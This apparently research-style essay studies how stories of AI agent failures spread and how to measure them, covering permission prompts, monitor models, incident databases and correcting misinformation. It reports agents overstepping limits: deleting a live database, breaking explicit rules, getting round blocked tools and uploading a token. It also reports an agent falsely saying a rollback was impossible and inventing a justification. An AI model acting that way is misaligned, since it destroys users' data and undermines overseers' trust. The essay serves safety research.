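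A change can follow a story without being caused by it. Replit users had been asking since at least January 2025 how to keep separate databases for testing and live use, and some had set up their own through another company. Replit began the rollout within two days, which suggests that its engineers had already done part of the work. But Masad's post and Replit's blog post of 29 July, as summarised by Plushcap (2025), both tied the change directly to Lemkin's case. The story probably led Replit to release the feature earlier, but nobody outside the company can tell whether by weeks or by a year.

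A citation in formal guidance doesn't show that a story changed the advice either. OWASP's mention of Replit shows that OWASP knew the story, but it had given much the same advice two years earlier. The story may only have made that advice more vivid.

The choice of hazards also biases the comparison towards stories. People remember the Replit incident partly because the chief executive replied and changed the product. Nobody appears to have run a fair test, which would start from a large set of incident reports, including those that companies ignored, and count how many led to a change within a fixed time.

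### What users do as they gain experience

Product changes can protect people who never heard the story behind them, but it is harder to establish whether stories also change users' own habits. The best data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, while those with 750 used it more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

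Anthropic's auto-approve figures can't show whether horror stories change habits. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, two months after the Replit story, so they can't be used to compare behaviour before and after Lemkin's post. Anthropic has not published daily figures around any later incident either. About a fifth of these users' early use still ran without any manual approval, and Anthropic later reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This could mean that the stories had little effect, but without them new users might have auto-approved 30% of the time instead of 20%.

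Anthropic prefers another reading, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions is evidence for this, because people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that intervening less did no obvious harm, though better models could explain both changes.

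The rise in interruptions looks smaller once you account for the length of a turn. An agent on auto-approve can do many things before it stops, so users have more time to interrupt it. If experienced users' turns contained 1.8 times as many actions as beginners' turns, the two groups would interrupt equally often per action. Beginners can also refuse a proposed command at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder accordingly made less of the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

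In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous action, but Anthropic does not say how many, so the figures do not clearly show that people interrupted for safety. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings push beginners towards approving every step.

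The most experienced users are unusual as well. Someone who joined on 19 September would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the study, 152 days later. People who lost work and gave up on the product would never have got that far. The rise in auto-approve could therefore come partly from cautious users leaving rather than from users changing their habits. Anthropic also sells agents and uses these findings to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action, so it has an interest in the more reassuring interpretation.

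On balance, the figures suggest that many heavy users still supervise their agents, but they don't show whether users do so at the right moments. Anthropic could test this by checking whether users interrupt more often just before an irreversible action than before a harmless one. It could also compare auto-approve rates in the weeks before and after the PocketOS story. Both readings could be right, since a story might persuade someone to make a backup without changing their approval settings.

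### How many actions cannot be undone

The study's figure for irreversible actions comes from the other companies' software, not from Claude Code. Of 998,481 tool calls (an agent's individual requests to use a tool), about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of these actions were probably what the user wanted, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on how often a mistake would be impossible to undo than to a rate of harm.

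Anthropic found signs of a safeguard, such as restricted permissions, in 80% of tool calls, and apparent human involvement in 73%. A model classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure for human involvement is probably lower. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test and reverse most of an agent's work. Mistakes are harder to undo when an agent writes to patients or moves money.

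### The habit of skipping permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The percentage alone cannot show fatigue. If 7% of requests deserved refusal, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93%, and so would someone who refused 7% at random. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse would be a more useful figure.

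Some folklore encourages people to turn off permission prompts altogether. Claude Code has an option for this called --dangerously-skip-permissions, and users call working this way "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In June 2025 the developer Peter Steinberger, who later created OpenClaw, wrote that he ran Claude Code without prompts, that this saved him an hour a day, and that it hadn't broken his Mac in two months. If he ran five sessions a day, that is about 300 sessions, and a clean record over that many is compatible with a disaster rate as high as one in 100.

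The advice can be sound under the right conditions. Willison has also praised working without prompts, but he recommends doing so inside a sandbox, where the agent cannot reach anything valuable. The option is easy to copy from a post, while the sandbox takes time to set up. People who skip the prompts also notice the time saved every day, and most will never see the rare disaster, so a horror story is at odds with much of their own experience.

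Companies have responded by trying to make the habit safer. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks risky actions before they run. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and acknowledges that it may be less safe for anyone who reads every request carefully.

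Cursor has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. When the system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer way without asking the user. Cursor made the system the default for new users, so it will reach many people who have never thought about the issue.

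Neither company presents its system as a response to a famous story. Gomes and McPeak explain theirs by saying that people tend to stop reading repeated prompts. They do not mention PocketOS, although Cursor was the tool involved in that incident. Anthropic takes its examples from an internal incident log, which includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token and others that tried to alter a production database. A company with such a log may have little need for public stories to discover hazards, though they can still affect how urgently it acts.

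### Why product developers act on some risks

In interviews for *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 IBM developers who build agents for customers how they decide which risks deserve time and money. Their agents worked in areas such as customer support, information technology and corporate services, so the study helps balance evidence from coding agents. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order.

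The developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether users would adopt it, and 12 the severity of failures once it was in use. Broader harms, such as lost jobs, got less attention. One developer put off dealing with the risk of an agent exploiting its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now."

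Eleven developers cited the legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations, so formal rules can change practice, at least when they carry penalties. Voluntary guidance seems to have less influence. Nine developers said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or expertise, and one spoke of having to "learn on your own". Lee and colleagues point out that frameworks for managing these risks exist. Part of the difficulty is using them to make a decision about a particular product, and 10 of the developers said they struggled to assess the risks at all.

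Lee and colleagues do not list horror stories among the main reasons they report. This is only weak evidence that stories don't matter, because the interviewers never asked about them directly, and a developer who worries about "production failures" may have a well-known one in mind. The developers did have stories of their own. One recalled that IBM's security team had flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", which contains everything else on a computer.

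Developers who knew about a risk did not always act on it. Of 35 developers, 22 complained about the engineering work that safeguards require, and 15 said some risks lay outside their control or responsibility. Twelve described a conflict between safety and performance, because limiting an agent's tools also makes it less useful. One had settled for a disclaimer, and called it "a crappy solution". All 35 came from one company and already had experience dealing with such risks, so developers elsewhere may well do less.

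### How often context files mention security

Anyone who reads a story can respond within a minute by adding a rule to a context file, so these files are a rough record of what developers worry about. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports a hand-coded sample of 332 files, of which 75.9% had instructions about testing but only 14.8% had instructions about security.

More recent figures are higher. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories and found security sections in an average of 29.9% across four file formats. That average gives each format equal weight, and counting every file equally gives about 33%. The two studies chose their projects differently and used different categories, so the higher figures don't show that horror stories doubled developers' interest in security within a year.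 Shanto and colleagues also found lists of dos and don'ts in about 81% of files, and some of those rules may protect data without appearing under a security heading.

The study's data on edits give a better idea of the direction of change. Developers added 116 security headings and removed 18. But they added far more headings than they removed in every category, and the ratio for security was only slightly higher than for rules about saving and submitting code. The study therefore offers little sign that concern about security surged in particular.

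A project's own failures may have more influence than public stories. For files that instruct GitHub Copilot, 48.2% of updates came within 14 days of a failed or heavily reviewed contribution by an agent. Some of this overlap would occur by chance. If a project averaged one such contribution a month, at random times, about 37% of two-week periods would contain at least one. For CLAUDE.md files, the largest share of updates, 65.2%, came in the same contribution as code changes. Shanto and colleagues caution that why a developer made a change cannot be determined from any of these patterns.

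The timing of edits in *Agent READMEs* also suggests that developers don't rush to add a rule after each mishap. In a sample of 100 commits, edits that fixed an existing instruction came a median of 54.5 hours after the previous change to a context file. Developers urgently trying to stop an agent from misbehaving would probably have made several attempts on the same day.

### Written rules, permission settings and separate databases

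A fast response to a story may not be effective. The fastest is to warn the agent, which Lemkin had already tried. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from his own company, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters before it deleted the database.

| Response to a deleted database | What it changes | How it can still fail |
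|---|---|---|
| A written prohibition | What the model reads | The model ignores it, or reads a different file |
| A permission setting | Which actions the software allows | The agent gets the same result by another route |
| A separate development database | Which data the agent can reach | A leftover password or connection still leads to the live data |
| A backup stored elsewhere | Whether a loss is permanent | The backup is old, or nobody has tested it |

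Written prohibitions have some effect. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, cites an experiment in which removing one sentence about the limits of a task raised the share of actions outside those limits from zero to 17.1%. But users also report agents breaking explicit rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a complaint that Claude Code repeatedly edited infrastructure files despite more than 30 pages of rules and a custom skill that required permission first. Another user reported that the agent broke a "never commit" rule and then invented a justification.

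A rule may also never reach the agent that needs it, because different agents read different instruction files. Shanto and colleagues found that 42.2% of the more popular projects with such files had more than one format. Of the 386 pairs of matching sections they compared from different files in the same project, 16.1% contained guidance that could lead agents to behave differently. A developer who reads about PocketOS and adds a prohibition to CLAUDE.md may leave AGENTS.md unchanged.

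Many written rules have no built-in control that enforces them. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and looked for security rules that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce in full. Only 4.4% had a matching control under the strictest standard, and up to about 16% did under looser ones. The controls can block an exact command, such as in the rule "do not run rails credentials", but they can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because none of them inspects the contents of a commit. Users can't tell this difference from the wording of a rule, and Claude Code doesn't tell them that a rule is only advice, even if they write "never" in capital letters.

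These percentages exclude rules a developer could enforce with a short script, and Yan did not check what other protections each project had. The search also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files. The finding is therefore that developers usually have to do extra work to enforce security rules, not that 95% of the rules go unenforced.

Permission settings can fail too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a complaint about an agent that read a forbidden folder of credentials by using a different tool from the one the user had blocked. An agent barred from one command can still write a script with the same effect. Replit's separation of databases is stronger because it does not depend on predicting which command the agent will choose. Replit's *Development and production* now describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy.

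Even this has limits. Replit tells users to check that their published app uses the database Replit manages, and that no connection to another database is stored among the app's passwords. Some users had set up a database through another company before July 2025 and would need to make these checks. SaaStr also noted that the new planning mode did not seem to enforce a code freeze.

Replit could respond quickly and well because it owned the agent, the database and the connection between them. PocketOS depended on separate companies for its coding tool, model and hosting. A customer in that position can write a new rule the same day, but has to wait for those companies to change their products.

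## How safety researchers can use folklore and correct it

To use folklore, researchers have to pick out the complaints that point to a real hazard, then measure the hazard by other means. Aviation and medicine have long experience with this. Correcting folklore is a separate problem, in which researchers have to change beliefs that people have already repeated to one another. Psychologists have run many experiments on that problem.

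### What aviation does with anecdotes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call, and the airline shared the lesson only with its own staff. In December a TWA flight got into similar trouble and crashed near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), founded in 1976, collects accounts of near misses from the whole industry. NASA runs it, and the FAA, which regulates American aviation, pays for it.

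Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew write the reports. NASA removes their names, and the FAA is not allowed to ask for them. The FAA also waives the penalty for people who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, crashes or people who had broken another rule in the previous five years.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and may telephone the reporter to fill in gaps. If a report describes a continuing hazard, they alert an organisation that can fix it, since ASRS has no power to do so itself. After one alert, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the airport in Charlotte found only that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. By the end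 of 2023 ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports, and less than 20% of them enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to work out distributions or trends, but recommends them for finding hazards. Reports to ASRS rose from about 400 a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, without a matching 22-fold rise in the danger of flying. They fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic kept much of the world's fleet on the ground.

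Forums have many stories about agents, but they lack analysts who follow up with the poster and report the hazard to somebody who can remove it. They also miss stories from people who cannot post, such as an employee whose agent copied customer records to a shared folder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model of confidential reporting.

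A version for AI agents would need a different incentive, because developers have no licence for a regulator to suspend. They mostly fear their employers and customers, so keeping names secret would matter more than immunity.

### Looking for side effects on Twitter

Some drug side effects are too rare to appear in clinical trials. Doctors and patients can report suspected cases, which the World Health Organization's programme collects in a database called VigiBase. Many patients also complain online. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these complaints could have revealed side effects early. The study, done for the European project WEB-RADR, searched millions of Twitter and Facebook posts from 2012 to 2015 about 75 drugs.

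Besides counting posts, they looked for symptoms that were reported disproportionately often for one drug. Suppose 6% of complaints about one drug mention dizziness, against 2% of complaints about all other drugs. The ratio of 3 might justify a closer look. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how many people take the drug, so the method is tempting for studying agents as well.

Caster and colleagues checked the results against 200 expert-validated safety signals and 62 changes to American drug labels. The ranking score below is the chance that a method ranks a genuine side effect above a false one, so random ranking would score 0.5.

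| Measure | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, 200 validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Ranking score, 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Validated signals found early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes found early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The posts did no better than chance, and Caster and colleagues advised against relying on them at the expense of other monitoring. But their software recognised side effects mainly by matching text strings. A later review, *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, called this method extremely basic even for its time and argued that it severely weakened the conclusion. Language models can now read posts far better, but they still can't find a side effect that nobody mentioned, or tell whether people mention one more often because it is in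 the news.

Some smaller studies were more encouraging. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box*, a review of research on drug warnings, label changes and withdrawals, reports that signals appeared, mostly on specialised health forums, three months to nine years before regulators acted. But research that starts with drugs known to be harmful cannot show how many false alarms the same forums would have raised about safe ones.

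For agents, this favours issue trackers and specialist forums over a general search of X. Measuring disproportion would not remove the bias towards dramatic failures either, since a famous deletion can raise one product's share of deletion stories for months. Researchers also cannot borrow a correction factor from medicine. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared posts on a patient website with official reports about a cholesterol drug. Only 2.5% of the pain that patients posted about was serious, compared with 38.2% in the official reports. Public posts about agents probably overrepresent serious failures instead.

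Researchers could repeat the WEB-RADR test on agents. They would need dozens of faults that companies had confirmed and dated, such as the bugs behind the complaints about Claude, and an equal number of plausible faults that investigators had ruled out. If researchers could not use posts to tell the two groups apart, a rise in complaints would be weak grounds for an alarm.

### Where a complaint about an agent can go

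In 2025 Shayne Longpre and others proposed a common form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for outside researchers who report in good faith, and a way to pass reports to every company affected. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI* (2026). They found that the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers didn't know the systems existed.

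Most of the AI companies' own reporting forms in the survey accept only vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so they don't cover an agent that falsely claims to have run the tests. The PocketOS deletion would also have been awkward to report because it involved three companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and the product it was used through, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

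FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts any kind of flaw. It has six required questions and can send one report to several companies, security agencies and databases at once. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found, and the team fixed what confused them. Nobody has yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

A good form for agents would also need fields for things that older software lacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts, recommends recording how independently the agent was acting, what it had delegated, what it remembered and which other agents it dealt with. Few angry posts contain any of this, so somebody would have to ask the people who wrote them.

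### What incident databases can add

Incident databases turn scattered stories into records that researchers can search, but most start from news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on 9,705 news reports of incidents, taken from several databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database favours surprising or controversial events and contains almost only English-language coverage.

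News-based records can also fail to separate tests from real events. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* gathers articles from September 2025 that all describe the same laboratory study of scheming. The monitor's software labels the entry a hazard, because nobody had reported actual harm. Yet it labels one of the articles an incident, on the grounds that the tests had already demonstrated harm, and it labels several others background.

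A single entry can also stand for one case or thousands. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Of those 12 entries, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composites, one of them about a statement by OpenAI on its users.

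*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) may be the most useful database for this purpose, because it covers agents specifically and draws on security advisories and researchers' disclosures as well as news. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a source and a quotation. They separate harm that occurred from harm that a researcher showed to be possible. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 24% of the records involved actual harm, but removing the ten largest sources raises that figure to 40%. The percentage therefore depends heavily on who publishes, and they rightly refuse to treat it as a failure rate.

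Kumar and colleagues use the registry's records to look for gaps in tests. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases for agents, has no such cases because every one involves an attacker's hidden instruction. An agent could pass all of them and still delete the wrong folder during ordinary use. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, but anyone can confirm the gap in InjecAgent by reading its test cases.

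### From a complaint to a rate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Yue suspected that her inbox was so large that the software had summarised the conversation to save space and left out her instruction. Her story was among the most repeated in the study of posts on X.

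The complaint contains the hypothesis that an agent breaks a restriction more often if the software has summarised the conversation since the user stated it. But the agent might instead lose track of instructions in any long session, summarised or not, or it might have taken a later message as permission. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes looking for causes in the system's design and the circumstances as well as in the agent's own mistakes, which helps investigators consider such alternatives. An investigator would first ask Yue for the version, the exact wording and the log.

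The test needs a fake mailbox with a few thousand messages. The user asks the agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval. In one version, the software summarises the conversation halfway through. In another, the conversation is just as long but fits in the model's context window, so the software doesn't summarise it. In a third, the software summarises the conversation and then repeats the user's instruction to wait for approval word for word. The researcher runs each version 200 times and counts the runs in which the agent deletes anything before approval.

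Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent deletes emails in 24 summarised runs, two unsummarised runs and three runs with the restriction repeated. The summary is then probably the cause, and repeating the restriction is a possible fix. If the first two versions had both failed 24 times, length would be the better explanation. Researchers should also read the logs, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends for agent tests in general, because a run with no deletions would look like a success even if the agent couldn't open the mailbox.

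The invented failure rate of 12%, with a margin of about 8% to 17%, applies only to this mailbox and this task. Rates from tests vary widely with the situation. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found serious misconduct in 0% of runs in a scenario about a mental-health chatbot and 83.3% in one about an education assistant. A researcher needs logs of ordinary use to find out how often Yue's problem occurs in practice.

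Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for the question: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is whoever or whatever is at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the event to count and T is the period. Yue's complaint then becomes "Among agent sessions in which a user stated a restriction in chat and the software later summarised the conversation, how many included a breach of that restriction in October?"

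AI laboratories are best placed to answer the question because they hold the logs. A laboratory could first improve its search using about 10,000 of its own employees' sessions, which raise fewer privacy problems than customers' sessions. Suppose it then searches a million sessions and finds 30,000 that fit the question. A model flags 600 of these as possible breaches. People read 200 of the 600 and confirm 120, which suggests that about 360 of the 600 are real breaches.

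They also need to read some of the 29,400 sessions the model did not flag. If they read 1,000 and find two breaches, the model probably missed about 59. The total is then about 419, or 1.4% of the sessions that fit the question, with a plausible range of roughly 1.2% to 1.9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from those two missed cases, so reading more unflagged sessions would improve the estimate more than reading more flagged ones.

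The laboratory could publish that 1.4% of sessions that were both restricted and summarised included a breach, or about one in 2,400 of all sessions. It should add the versions and dates, how many breaches did lasting damage, and the code for the mailbox test. A user could then move restrictions from the chat into a permission setting, and a rival laboratory could run the same test on its own agent.

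### What corrections change

People often keep using information after accepting that it is false. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers still tended to mention the paint when asked why there had been so much smoke. They mentioned the paint much less if they also learned of evidence of arson, which gave them another cause for the fire to replace the one the correction had removed.

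In 2017 Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments, covering 52 samples and 6,878 participants. Corrections reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, a large effect. But people who had read the false claim and its correction still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations from people who had read neither. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies and found a much smaller remaining effect, a correlation of only 0.05 in size. In both analyses, corrections helped but some of the false belief remained.

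Claims already in circulation are harder to correct than claims researchers make up for a study. In 2018 Walter and Sheila Murphy combined 65 studies and found a correlation between correction and belief of 0.48 for made-up claims, but only 0.14 for those already in circulation. Correction therefore explains about 23% and 2% of the variation in belief, respectively (the squares of the correlations). Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well after a delay or when the claim has been repeated many times, and better when they come from whoever spread the claim.

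Corrections seem unlikely to backfire, though researchers used to worry that they would. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some American conservatives believed more firmly that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later looked for the same effect on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and never found it. Repeating the false claim to deny it also seems safe, since Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2017 that corrections worked better when they restated the claim.

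Giving people statistics does not replace giving them an explanation. In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people a video of an interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or cruel. The video strongly affected what viewers thought of guards in general, even when the researchers had told them that this guard was not typical. However, a 2015 analysis by Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do.

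Statistics lose their effect on people's beliefs faster than stories do. Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann gave people either a statistic or a story about products, then measured their beliefs immediately and a day later. Over that day, the effect of the statistic shrank by 73% and that of the story by 32%. A developer who reads a failure rate and a story about a lost database on the same day will probably remember the story better the next day. Researchers who publish a failure rate should therefore include a story about a typical case.

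### Correcting the Replit story

The Replit story is a good candidate for correction because the event happened but many people believe the wrong ending. Even Kumar and colleagues, who are careful about evidence, introduce it as a case of "real data loss" without adding that Jason Lemkin recovered the data. A correction might read:

In July 2025 a Replit agent deleted the live database of an app Jason Lemkin was building, after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible, and many retellings end there, but the agent was wrong and Lemkin got his data back. The agent could reach the live data because the app used one database for both testing and real use. Lemkin had given his order in a chat message, and no setting enforced it. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but nobody has shown that this explains the deletion. Replit has since separated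 the test and live databases, but it has not published how often its agents delete live data. Keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach protects against this kind of loss, and it is worth trying to restore data even if an agent reports that it is gone.

The draft opens with the recovery because most retellings omit it and some people will read only the first sentence. It repeats "panicked" to replace that explanation with the shared database, as arson replaced the original explanation for the warehouse fire. The draft can do this only because Replit's own repairs support the new explanation. The explanation for the 48,000 deleted files rests on one developer's analysis, and a correction that presented it as settled would start new folklore.

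Lemkin would be the best person to publish the correction, since he told the story first and has no reason to protect Replit. If he doesn't, a researcher could post it as a reply to a popular retelling, where later readers will see both. Before posting it widely, the researcher could test it by showing some people the retelling alone, others a bare denial and others the full correction. A week later, the researcher would ask everyone what they would do if an agent told them a database could not be recovered. Their answers would show whether the correction had changed how they would act, which matters more than whether they remember Lemkin's name.

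### Who should be believed about rates

Companies have an interest in calling an embarrassing story unrepresentative. They may be right, but outsiders usually can't tell. Official filings are little help. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to American investors, but had to leave out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For the companies it included, a match meant only that a filing had mentioned the relevant type of risk. When a filing had not mentioned it, the study could not determine whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

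A company that calls a reported failure "unrepresentative" is making a claim about frequency, so it should publish how many such failures it counted and out of how many cases. Without those figures, readers have no reason to believe the company over the original post. Aviation also doesn't leave airlines to assess their own incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. No independent body collects reports of everyday agent failures, and university researchers with access to logs are probably the closest available substitute.

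A harder objection is that an accurate rate can reassure people who ought to worry. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent wastes ten minutes in one session out of 20 and deletes three weeks of work, or 120 hours, in one out of 100,000. On average, the wasted time loses 30 seconds per session and the deletion about four. Anyone who went by these averages would work on the wasted time first, even though only the deletion could ruin a business.

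Researchers should therefore publish a separate rate for each level of severity, with an upper limit on the rate of any kind of damage they have not yet seen. They should also investigate the worst failures individually, such as an agent destroying medical records or breaking out of a test, even if one happens only once in a billion sessions. In aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board instead of processing them, and the board investigates crashes individually, however rare they are.

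The objection that outsiders cannot check published rates is largely correct. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that figures such as the number of accounts Anthropic has banned reflect how much a company invests in detection. Suppose one company detects 80% of its agent's serious failures and publishes a rate of 40 per million sessions, while another detects 25% and publishes a rate of 20. The true rates are 50 and 80, so the company with the lower published rate has the worse agent.

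Companies could make their figures more credible by planting known failures in the logs and publishing the share that their monitors catch. Current law requires little of this. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to combine or publish those reports. California's law covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of companies, and requires no public disclosure.

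Outsiders can still check part of the work. They can rerun a published test, or compare a company's rate with one from logs that users have donated. An auditor with access could choose which sessions to read instead of accepting the company's selection. These checks would not reveal that a company had left its worst sessions out of the records, though an auditor might notice if the logs contained fewer sessions than the company had billed for.
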